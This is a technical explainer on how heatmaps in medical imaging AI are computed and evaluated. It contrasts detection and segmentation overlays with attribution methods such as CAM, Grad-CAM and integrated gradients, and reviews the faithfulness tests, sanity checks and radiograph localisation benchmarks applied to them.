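# Model output overlays and post-hoc attribution maps in medical imaging: what each shows and which one clinical studies tested

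## Two kinds of heatmap that look alike

Artificial intelligence software for medical imaging analyses radiographs (X-ray images), CT and MRI scans, mammograms or ultrasound, usually with a neural network trained on earlier patients' images. Besides giving a number such as "pneumonia: 0.87", many of these systems mark the scan with a box, an outline or a translucent layer of colour. Any such coloured layer is called a heatmap because of how it looks, and heatmaps that look the same can come from quite different calculations.

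A red patch over the right lung on a chest radiograph can mean one of two things. It may mark a finding, meaning the software estimates that an abnormality such as pneumonia lies at that spot. Or the software may have given the whole image a score for pneumonia, and the red marks the pixels that raised that score more than pixels elsewhere did. A radiologist can check a finding against the patient with a CT scan or a follow-up film, but checking whether those pixels raised the score requires experiments on the software.

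An output overlay shows the output a model was trained to produce at each marked location. An attribution map, which much of the literature calls a saliency map, is computed after a classification to estimate how much each region contributed to the score.

### Classification, detection and segmentation

Image-analysis networks do one or more of three jobs. Classification gives the whole image a single number, the image-level score, for the presence of a finding anywhere in it. Detection draws a box around each finding, and segmentation assigns individual pixels to it. A network trained for detection or segmentation is a localiser.

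The jobs need different training labels, and some labels take much more work to produce than others. A classifier needs only a yes or no for each image, which can be extracted from the radiologists' reports that hospitals already hold. The public NIH ChestX-ray14 collection has 112,120 chest radiographs with labels for 14 findings, all text-mined from reports. Boxes and outlines have to be drawn by a radiologist. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) set aside 21,834 NIH radiographs for testing, only 171 of which have a radiologist's box.

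Attribution maps became common largely because a team with only image labels can train a classifier and compute a map from it, without paying anyone to draw outlines. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which 37% of diagnostic test studies in radiology used some form of explainable AI, and describes visual maps as the most common form. Many researchers then treat the map as a detection. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) points out that clinical researchers use saliency maps for detection and segmentation, although the maps were not designed for either. It recommends training a localiser when a location is needed.

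### Four sources of a mark

Some systems compute the image-level score from a map. The network estimates how likely the finding is in each region, and a pooling step combines these estimates into one number. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a mammography system close to this pattern. Each value in its map lies between 0 and 1, and the average of the highest values gives a prediction for the whole image. The map also selects patches for a second, more detailed network. The final score is computed from features of both the whole image and those patches, so the map influences the score but does not determine it alone.

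Other products show a classifier's score beside an outline drawn by a separate localiser network. The two can disagree, so an image may score high with nothing outlined, or score low and still have an outline. The outline may be an excellent guide to the disease, but it doesn't explain the score because it played no part in producing it. Some designs instead train one model to classify and segment at once. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* lists these designs and saliency maps as two routes to "explainability". Grouping them this way causes a good deal of confusion, because a segmentation shows where the model places the disease, which may not be what drove the classification.

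Attribution maps are computed after the model has produced its output. The easiest method to picture is occlusion, which *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applied to a lung cancer model. The study masked one region of a CT image at a time and recorded how the malignancy score changed. Regions whose masking changed the score count as important. Each map requires many runs of the network, which was feasible because the study used only 20 images. Other methods, most notably Grad-CAM, produce a map from the network's internal values with far less computation. Harrison.ai offers several kinds of attribution map for its radiology model, and its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that they "should not be read as a direct delineation of pathology".

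The last source is the researchers themselves, who draw the box or heatmap and present it to participants as an AI's work. The result is a simulated explanation. This method lets researchers decide exactly when the "AI" is wrong and hold the quality of the marks constant. They learn how clinicians respond to a certain kind of picture, but not whether any working system produces such pictures or errs in the same places.

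The boundary between these categories is not sharp. For a common design of classifier, Chapagai and colleagues show that one kind of attribution map, the class activation map, adds up to the image-level score apart from fixed constants. They call the map a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. This makes such a classifier very similar to the mammography design of Shen and colleagues. The remaining difference is that the mammography network has to form its map in order to run, whereas the ordinary classifier reaches its score without one, and someone assembles the map later for display. Both networks learn from image labels alone, without location labels, so the accuracy of the locations on their maps needs a separate test.

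Readers cannot tell the two kinds apart by name and have to check a paper's methods section. Shen and colleagues call their built-in map a saliency map. *Detecting Disease in Radiographs with Intuitive Confidence*, a 2015 chest X-ray paper, uses the same term for a map of how confident the software is that each region of lung is abnormal, which is an output overlay. The "saliency maps" in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, a breast ultrasound study, mark where the system identified possible lesions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of bone radiographs, describes its salience map as the area the model used to arrive at its output.

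### Correct about the patient, faithful to the model

An output overlay can be right or wrong about the patient. For example, a box marking a tumour can be checked against radiologists' outlines, biopsies or later scans. Researchers may count hits, meaning findings for which the map's highest point falls inside the reference region, or measure how much the marked area overlaps with that region. Overlap is the stricter test, since a mark can be in the right place but cover too much or too little.

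An attribution map is meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, whether or not they show disease. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Suppose a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) has learned to respond to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. A faithful map for this classifier would highlight the tube. A radiologist who took the map for a detection would call it a miss, but exposing a model that relies on the wrong thing is what an attribution map is for. An unfaithful map might highlight the collapsed lung and hide the model's reliance on the tube.

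A similar hazard exists in a real dataset of 3,064 brain MRI slices on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used these slices in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Earlier research had shown that software can distinguish the tumour types in this dataset using non-tumour information, including cues from anatomy and from how the slices were selected. So neither high accuracy on these slices nor a heatmap that overlaps the tumour proves that a classifier uses the tumour.

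The same team compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The map's peak fell inside the tumour in 36% of images with the consistency-trained model and 27% with the ordinary one. The consistency-trained model did better on one of three tests of faithfulness, worse on another and the same on the third. The comparison used one dataset and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about the training method in general, but it shows that location can improve without a matching improvement in faithfulness.

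Tests of faithfulness can themselves be unreliable. The usual test, deletion, hides regions of the image in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. The result depends on how the regions are hidden. In a breast MRI classifier, Poolpol and colleagues measured the area under the falling confidence curve, where lower is better. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, almost the same as a random ordering at 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random ordering 0.512. Black patches probably lower confidence whichever region they cover, because nothing in the training images looks like them. A poor score may therefore be due to the test as much as to the map.

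The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* infers faithfulness from a plausible location, despite its own warning. On a set of chest radiographs, the highlighted region fell within the radiologist's box in 90.2% of cases, while the model's answers were correct in 61.2%, and the report takes this as evidence of genuine visual grounding. But a map that merely highlighted the usual site of each finding would also fall within the box in some cases, and counting those cases cannot distinguish it from a map of what produced the answer.

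### What a reader study can show

Even a correct and faithful mark may not help the person looking at it. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without assistance, and their answers are scored against a reference such as biopsy results or an expert panel. In a crossover design, every clinician reads every image both ways, usually weeks apart so that memory fades. In a sequential design, the clinician commits to an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. A parallel design assigns different clinicians to different conditions.

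US regulation of detection software relies largely on this kind of evidence. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers systems that "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image. Manufacturers of many such systems must show that they improve readers' performance. The definition is based on a mark's purpose, however the software computed it. The guidance also lists display features that can change the outcome: whether the marks appear during or after the first reading, their size and shape, whether the border is solid or dashed, how close they are to the abnormality, and how many there are. Two studies of the same algorithm could therefore get different results because of the display alone.

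To measure what a heatmap adds, a reader study has to compare readers who see the AI's score and the heatmap with readers who see only the score. Suppose radiologists find 70% of cancers unaided and 80% with both the score and the heatmap. If radiologists with the score alone also found 80%, the heatmap would have added nothing. If they found 74%, the heatmap would account for six of the ten points gained. A study that only compares AI plus heatmap with no AI cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot attribute any of the gain to the heatmap.

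This may not matter much for a detection device. The box is the product, and a hospital deciding whether to buy it wants to know how its radiologists perform with and without it. It matters a great deal for an attribution map, because the map is supposed to add something to a prediction the reader already has. Even comparing the score alone with the score plus the map wouldn't show whether the map's content changed the reader's performance, since any coloured patch may slow a reader down or draw the eye. Showing that would require a comparison with a deliberately uninformative map.

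Average accuracy can also hide harm from overreliance, which occurs when clinicians accept wrong AI advice they could have rejected. Overreliance can grow while overall accuracy rises if the AI is right often enough. To measure it, a study needs cases the AI gets wrong and a record of what the clinician would have answered alone. A sequential design provides that record for each case.

Explanations may help doctors catch an AI's mistakes or make doctors more likely to accept them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the map was expected to let participants judge whether the AI's answer came from an appropriate part of the image. This safeguard works only if the map is faithful and wrong answers tend to come with visibly misplaced maps. The second condition is doubtful, because in the chest radiographs that Chapagai and colleagues examined, maps for wrong findings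 were usually as anatomically plausible as maps for correct ones. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a concern from the work of computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi that an explanation makes doctors trust a recommendation more even when it is mistaken.

Any study of marked images therefore has to report what appeared on the image, what produced it, and what readers in the comparison arm saw instead. A paper that reports a benefit from "saliency maps" might have shown readers lesion outlines from a localiser and compared them with reading without AI. That result would be evidence for a detection device but not for attribution maps.

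## How each kind of map is computed

The most common attribution maps are computed from a coarse grid of spatial information that an ordinary image classifier holds shortly before it produces its score. The classifier is usually a convolutional network, in which each convolutional layer slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The last of these layers produces a stack of grids called feature maps, or channels, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Chapagai and colleagues used a common design, DenseNet-121, which turns a chest radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. The network then averages each channel down to one number (average pooling). A final linear layer multiplies each average by a learned weight for the finding, then sums the results and a constant, the bias. The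 total is the raw image-level score, which a fixed curve converts into a probability between 0 and 1.

### Class activation maps

Averaging throws away position. The class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, recovers it by applying the classifier's weights to the channels before the averaging:

M_c(u,v) = Σ_k w_kc A_k(u,v)

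A_k(u,v) is the value of channel k in the cell at position (u,v), w_kc is the weight that links channel k to finding c, and M_c(u,v) is the cell's contribution to the score for that finding.

For example, a model might have two channels on a grid of four cells. Channel 1 is (4, 0; 0, 0) and channel 2 is (0, 0; 0, 2), where the semicolon separates the rows. The weights are 1 and −1, and the bias is 0. The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. The CAM is (4, 0; 0, −2), which shows that the top left cell raised the score and the bottom right cell lowered it.

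The cells of this CAM add up to 2, which is four times the score. The match is no accident. Pooling and weighting both consist of additions and multiplications by constants, so their order makes no difference to the total. For a grid of H by W cells, with score z_c and bias b_c:

sum of M_c(u,v) over all cells = H × W × (z_c − b_c)

Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, so their map added up to the score itself.

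### Grad-CAM

CAM works only for networks that end in pooling and a single linear layer. To use it on older designs, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers and retrain, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient of the score at a cell measures how fast the score would change if that cell's value changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each channel, uses the averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero:

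α_kc = average of ∂z_c/∂A_k(u,v) over all cells

L_c(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k α_kc A_k(u,v))

In the four-cell example, each cell contributes a quarter of its channel's average, so the gradients are 1/4 throughout channel 1 and −1/4 throughout channel 2. The weighted sum is (1, 0; 0, −0.5), which is the CAM divided by four. The last step sets the negative cell to zero, leaving (1, 0; 0, 0).

Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want only the regions that favour a class, and they reason that negative pixels probably belong to other categories. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but it is less convincing for a radiograph classifier that scores each finding separately, because there a negative cell is evidence against the finding. In the example, that evidence halved the score from 1 to 0.5, but the Grad-CAM map does not show it.

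Averaging gradients causes a different problem in networks that do not pool. Suppose the final layer has a separate weight for every cell, a single channel holds (3, 3; 0, 0), and the weights are (1, 0; 0, 0). The network ignores the top right cell. But the average weight is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives (0.75, 0.75; 0, 0), marking the ignored cell as strongly as the one that produced the whole score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives (3, 0; 0, 0) here. The paper proves that HiResCAM shows the cells' true contributions in any network that ends in one fully connected layer, meaning a layer with its own weight for every cell of every channel. Neither method is guaranteed to do this in a network that ends in several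 such layers.

Because of this difference, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin computed both maps for a chest CT classifier, using the same scan and lung findings in each comparison. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and heart. These were selected examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM maps overlapped the relevant organ less well than HiResCAM maps did for five CT network designs.

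Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this more directly in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built a classifier that could not use the lower part of the image and then computed its maps. Most CAM methods, including Grad-CAM, still gave positive values to areas that could not have affected the output.

This averaging flaw does not affect the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues. In a network with average pooling, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing, and CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree at the last convolutional layer except for the discarded negative values. A paper that reports "Grad-CAM" therefore needs to name the network, because the same formula can be exact or misleading depending on the network's design.

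A map's visual appeal does not help distinguish these cases. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers a Grad-CAM map and a HiResCAM map for each of 250 combinations of photograph and object. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object, although only HiResCAM is exact for the networks in that experiment.

### From numbers to colours

Before displaying these grids, software enlarges them to the size of the image and interpolates between cells. In a 10 by 10 map of a radiograph 320 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the heatmap's smooth contours come from the enlargement.

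The software also rescales the values, usually by dividing by the map's own maximum. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, explain that researchers do this because raw values differ vastly from one image to the next. Rescaling makes maps easy to compare by eye, but it removes all information about how strong the evidence was. In the table below, only the two active cells of the worked example change.

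| Channel 1, top left | Channel 2, bottom right | Score | Probability | Grad-CAM map as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | (1, 0; 0, 0) |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 51% | (1, 0; 0, 0) |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 99% | (1, 0; 0, 0) |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 27% | (1, 0; 0, 0) |

All four patients would get the same red patch in the same place. The first three rows differ only in the strength of the evidence, which scaling hides. In the last row, the evidence against the finding outweighs the evidence for it, but removing negative values hides this. Any map with at least one positive cell has a brightest point after scaling, even in a healthy patient with a very low score.

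### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Other attribution maps assign a value to each pixel instead of each coarse cell. The simplest uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is entirely responsible for the output.

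Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, often all black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x, collecting gradients on the way. The attribution of pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

where F is the network's output. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image. The choice of baseline matters, because a pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero. With a black baseline, very dark pixels tend to receive little. That is awkward for radiographs, in which air is dark and the air of a pneumothorax is the finding itself.

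SmoothGrad, introduced by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), reduces the speckle in raw gradient maps. They suspected that the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people. The method adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's intensity range worked well on their photographs, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They had no record of which pixels the network used and judged the maps by eye, so their comparison shows only that the maps look cleaner.

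They also found that colour choices could change the impression a map gave. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black unless the software caps their values, and showing absolute values gives evidence for and against a class the same colour. Such displays hide some useful properties of the methods. For example, a reader cannot see from a rescaled integrated-gradients map that its values have a meaningful sum.

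### The weight-randomisation test

A map can look sensible even when it has almost nothing to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by comparing maps computed before and after the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Randomising the weights destroys whatever the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

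The weight-randomisation test has two versions. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down, randomising more of the network at each step. The other randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, to show which layers a map depends on. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network.

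On everyday images, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of the right object is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the model's output.

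Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the team included the signs, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the comparison includes signs, and a map displayed without them shows only the absolute values, whose ranking barely changed.

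The cascading test also requires a threshold for how much a map must change. Arun and colleagues, who applied the test to chest radiographs, compared each original map with the map from the fully randomised network. A method passed if the two maps were less alike than maps of different patients usually are, which the team estimated from 50 random pairs. Guided Backpropagation passed by this standard.

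*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one prominent object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The study built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the check on them.

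The test is best treated as a minimum requirement. Failing it counts heavily against a method, at least when the images allow the map to change. A map that passes depends on the weights in some way, but it can still have errors as large as the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. The test also doesn't use any information about where the disease is.

### Probability maps and pooling

When a system computes its score from a probability map, the pooling rule determines which regions affect the score. For example, max pooling a local probability map of (0.90, 0.10; 0.05, 0.20) gives an image-level score of 0.90, the highest value. If the software colours every cell above 0.15, it colours the top-left and bottom-right cells, but only the top-left cell set the score. The bottom-right value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90 without changing the score. So even when the score comes straight from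 the map, the coloured area is not the same as the area that determined the score. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest radiograph product, uses max pooling.

Average pooling would turn the same map into a score of about 0.31. It suits findings that spread over much of the image, but a small nodule that fills one cell in a hundred barely changes the average. The choice of pooling also affects what a network learns from image labels. With max pooling, training on an image corrects the network's output only at the cell with the highest value. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling rewards a network for finding every informative part of an object, while max pooling rewards it for finding just one. In their comparison on photographs, the localisation error rate was slightly lower with average pooling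 (56.4%) than with max pooling (57.8%), and the two networks classified about equally well.

Neither form of pooling explains how the network arrived at 0.90, its estimate that the finding is present in the top left cell. The network calculated that number from pixels through the same kind of opaque layers that produce a classifier's score, so an output overlay does not show why the model reached its result. Boxes do not show this either, and some researchers compute attribution maps for object detectors to investigate how the boxes are produced. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomisation tests to such maps.

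A local probability can depend on pixels outside the coloured cell. The part of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field, and it grows with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) show how to calculate it in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. With two layers of filters 3 pixels wide, each final cell depends on a strip 5 pixels wide, or 7 if the first filter moves in steps of two pixels. The documentation for their software, *receptive field*, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, and 1,027 for the version with 101. On a 320-pixel radiograph, a cell near the centre of a ResNet-50 grid can therefore depend on the entire image.

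Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence on a cell falls off from the centre of the cell's receptive field, roughly along a bell curve. In a network for segmenting street scenes, each cell could in theory draw on 505 by 505 pixels, but the region with a noticeable effect was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. That region was still several times wider than one cell.

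Designers want this width because a small patch of grey is hard to interpret without its surroundings. But context can also raise a local probability for the wrong reason. A network might assign 0.90 for pneumothorax to the top of a lung partly because of a chest drain lower down, and the overlay would colour the top of the lung. If the lung has collapsed there, the overlay marks the right place but doesn't show the drain's influence. Similarly, a CAM gives the exact contributions of cells but not of the pixels beneath them.

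### A score and an outline from separate networks

A classifier might give a radiograph a pneumothorax probability of 0.12, well below its alarm threshold of 0.5, while a separately trained segmenter gives 0.70 to a strip of pixels along the edge of the lung and outlines it. The reader then has two conflicting estimates about the patient and no explanation of either. Annalise's chest radiograph software also takes its overlay and its score from different networks.

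A Grad-CAM map of the same classifier could also show a patch of colour beside a low score, because scaling to the maximum would brighten any weak positive evidence. An outline beside a low score is a reason to look at that spot again, since a network trained to find the disease has marked it, but a scaled attribution map is not.

### Why an exact map is not a trained localiser

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the cells of the CAM add up to the score, apart from fixed constants. This does not show that the network can localise, because the cells would add up to the same score even if every one were in the wrong place.

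Training a classifier compares its score with a yes-or-no label for the whole image, and the score depends only on the sum of the map's values. The maps (4, 0; 0, −2) and (0, −2; 4, 0) both give a score of 0.5, so they produce the same training error. If the disease is at the top left, the first map is right and the second is badly wrong. Training a localiser compares the map itself with a radiologist's box or outline, so the second map would be penalised.

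Still, the disease is often the most reliable clue to the label, so the map often highlights it. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes from their CAMs on a large photograph benchmark and got an error rate of 42.9%. Hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes lowered it to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. A network of the same basic design as theirs is a fairer comparison, and it reached 26.7% when trained with boxes.

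Better classifiers would not necessarily close this gap. Choe and colleagues prove that image labels alone can be insufficient to locate an object, even for a network that has learned the statistics perfectly. In their example, water may predict the label "duck" more strongly than a duck's feet do, since the feet are usually hidden. A map of how strongly each patch suggests "duck" then ranks water above feet, and any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The same could happen in a radiograph. If a chest drain predicts the label "pneumothorax" more strongly than a faint lung edge does, no threshold will select the edge and leave out the drain.

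CAM values have no fixed scale and are not probabilities of disease in a cell, so someone has to choose a threshold for where the marked region ends. Zhou and colleagues set it at 20% of the maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%. Choe and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the data and the network, and that researchers who tune it are using location labels, which these methods are meant to do without. When Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of images with known locations, five later techniques brought no major improvement over CAM. On the large photograph benchmark, a localiser trained directly on that set, which had ten images per class, worked better than any of these methods.

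Choe and colleagues suggest making the misleading cue less informative by adding images that contain it without the object, such as ponds without ducks. For pneumothorax, these would be radiographs of patients whose lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in place.

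## Attribution maps and trained localisers on the same radiographs

Arun and colleagues measured how much better trained localisers mark disease than attribution maps do. They used two public sets of chest radiographs, one with radiologists' outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes around pneumonia. The study, posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021, used network designs that were standard at the time.

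For each disease, the team trained two classifiers, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, on image labels alone, and a localiser on the radiologists' marks. The pneumothorax localiser was a U-Net, which gives a probability for every pixel, and the pneumonia localiser was a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. The classifiers and localisers were about equally good at telling whether an image showed the disease, as measured by the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.889 for InceptionV3 and 0.893 for the U-Net. For pneumonia, it was 0.936 for InceptionV3 and 0.949 for the RetinaNet. A large gap in localisation would therefore not be due to the classifiers failing to recognise the disease.

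### Scoring a map against an outline

Suppose a finding covers 5 pixels, and a map marks its 10 brightest pixels, which include 4 of those 5. Precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to the finding, is 4/10. Recall, the share of the finding that is marked, is 4/5. Intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either, is 4/11, or 0.36. The hit rate depends only on whether the brightest pixel falls within the finding, so it doesn't measure the extent of the overlap.

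All of these except the hit rate depend on how many pixels count as marked. To avoid choosing a threshold, Arun and colleagues tried every one, plotted precision against recall, and measured the area under the curve (AUPRC). A perfect map scores 1. A map that ranked pixels at random would score roughly the share of the image the finding covers, 0.05 in this example. Scores for large and small findings are therefore not comparable. Boxes are also easier targets than outlines, because they have simple shapes and include some of the tissue around the finding.

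### Eight maps, two localisers and an average

The eight attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, a combination of the last two called Guided Grad-CAM, and XRAI. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients, divides the image into small regions, ranks them by relevance to the prediction, and merges them into larger ones.

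The team also averaged all the radiologists' marks from the training and validation images into a map and used that same map for every test image.

| Map | AUPRC, pneumothorax outlines | AUPRC, pneumonia boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (lowest of the eight) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of radiologists' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (highest of the eight) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Trained localiser | 0.404 | 0.596 |

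The localisers did significantly better than all eight methods on both diseases. The comparison with the average is stronger evidence against the maps, because the average shows where a disease usually appears without using the patient's radiograph. On pneumonia, the average scored higher than Grad-CAM and every other method except XRAI. On pneumothorax, four methods were significantly worse than the average, and Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it.

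The average is also a more sensible baseline than a score of 0. XRAI's gain over the average was 31% of the U-Net's on pneumothorax and 41% of the RetinaNet's on pneumonia. Its scores varied greatly between patients, with a standard deviation on pneumothorax (0.240) that was larger than the mean.

The localisers had an advantage. The U-Net was trained on 1,931 radiographs with outlined pneumothoraces and scored against similar outlines, whereas the classifiers were trained without outlines. The experiment therefore compares training methods as well as maps. This is the right comparison for a hospital that wants to locate disease, since it will be choosing between systems built in these two ways.

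### Randomised and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues also applied the cascading weight-randomisation test. Five of the eight methods failed it on pneumothorax, including XRAI, the best localiser of the eight. Only XRAI and integrated gradients failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both diseases.

Grad-CAM barely passed the randomisation test on pneumothorax. The similarity between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.430 (1 means identical), just below the threshold of 0.435. It passed comfortably on pneumonia, with a similarity of 0.369 against a threshold of 0.542. XRAI failed on pneumothorax because its maps stayed far too similar, at 0.814 against a threshold of 0.631.

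XRAI maps can locate disease well yet barely change when the network's weights are random, probably because XRAI takes the borders of its regions from the radiograph itself. Two XRAI maps of the same patient therefore share many shapes whatever the network has learned. The paper describes XRAI as invariant to the trained parameters, but in its own localisation results, XRAI maps from trained networks matched the radiologists' marks significantly better than those from random networks, so the weights do affect which regions it selects. SmoothGrad is more worrying because, on pneumonia, its maps from a random network matched the boxes better than its maps from the trained one.

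Two further tests compared maps from separately trained networks. The repeatability test compared two InceptionV3 networks trained from different starting points, and the reproducibility test compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet-121. XRAI had the highest similarity in both tests. Its repeatability was 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia, and its reproducibility was 0.487 and 0.754. SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability, 0.176 on pneumothorax and 0.270 on pneumonia. Among the trained localisers, repeatability was 0.976 for two U-Nets on pneumothorax and 0.802 for two RetinaNets on pneumonia. XRAI was the only attribution method to exceed a localiser's repeatability, and it did so only on pneumonia.

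These two results are weaker evidence against the maps than they appear. Two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different image features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Two U-Nets learn to copy the same outlines, and both leave most of each image blank, which makes their outputs more similar. High repeatability alone also doesn't make a map good, since the average of the radiologists' marks would score a perfect 1. Low repeatability still matters to users, because the coloured area on a patient's scan could move after a routine retraining that left the model's accuracy unchanged.

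### Radiologists as the benchmark

CheXlocalize, a benchmark published in 2022, compared attribution maps with radiologists instead of trained localisers. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the 668 test radiographs of CheXpert, a large public collection. Three other radiologists, told which findings were present in each image, then outlined them too, to measure how closely experts agree. CheXlocalize tested seven attribution methods and three network designs. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the main comparison used that pair.

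Grad-CAM's average IoU with the reference outlines was 24.0% lower than the comparison radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%.

For two findings, though, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference significantly better than the radiologists did: atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1% higher. This probably reflects how radiologists draw outlines more than skill at finding disease. Consolidation often has vague edges, and a broad patch of colour may overlap with one radiologist's generous outline better than another radiologist's tight one does. On hit rate, which ignores edges, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any of the ten findings and did worse on seven.

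Size and shape accounted for much of the variation. The team scaled each feature from 0 for the lowest value within a given finding to 1 for the highest. Moving from the smallest example to the largest was associated with a 0.566 increase in Grad-CAM's IoU, and moving from the least to the most elongated with a 0.425 decrease. Irregular shape was also associated with a lower IoU. A map that starts as a coarse grid would be expected to fail this way, because a small nodule may fill only part of one cell and a thin strip crosses many cells without filling any.

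A classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its map. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Across all findings, overlap rose with the classifier's confidence, but the rank correlation was only 0.285. Part of that correlation may come from the analysis itself, which blanked any map whose score fell below a cut-off.

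Researchers still use these outlines. For example, *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2025 paper on a classifier that works on image patches, uses them to compare the classifier's maps with Grad-CAM's. On CheXpert findings with a radiologist benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues report Grad-CAM hit rates of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a newer type of network, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

### Two explanations for a low score

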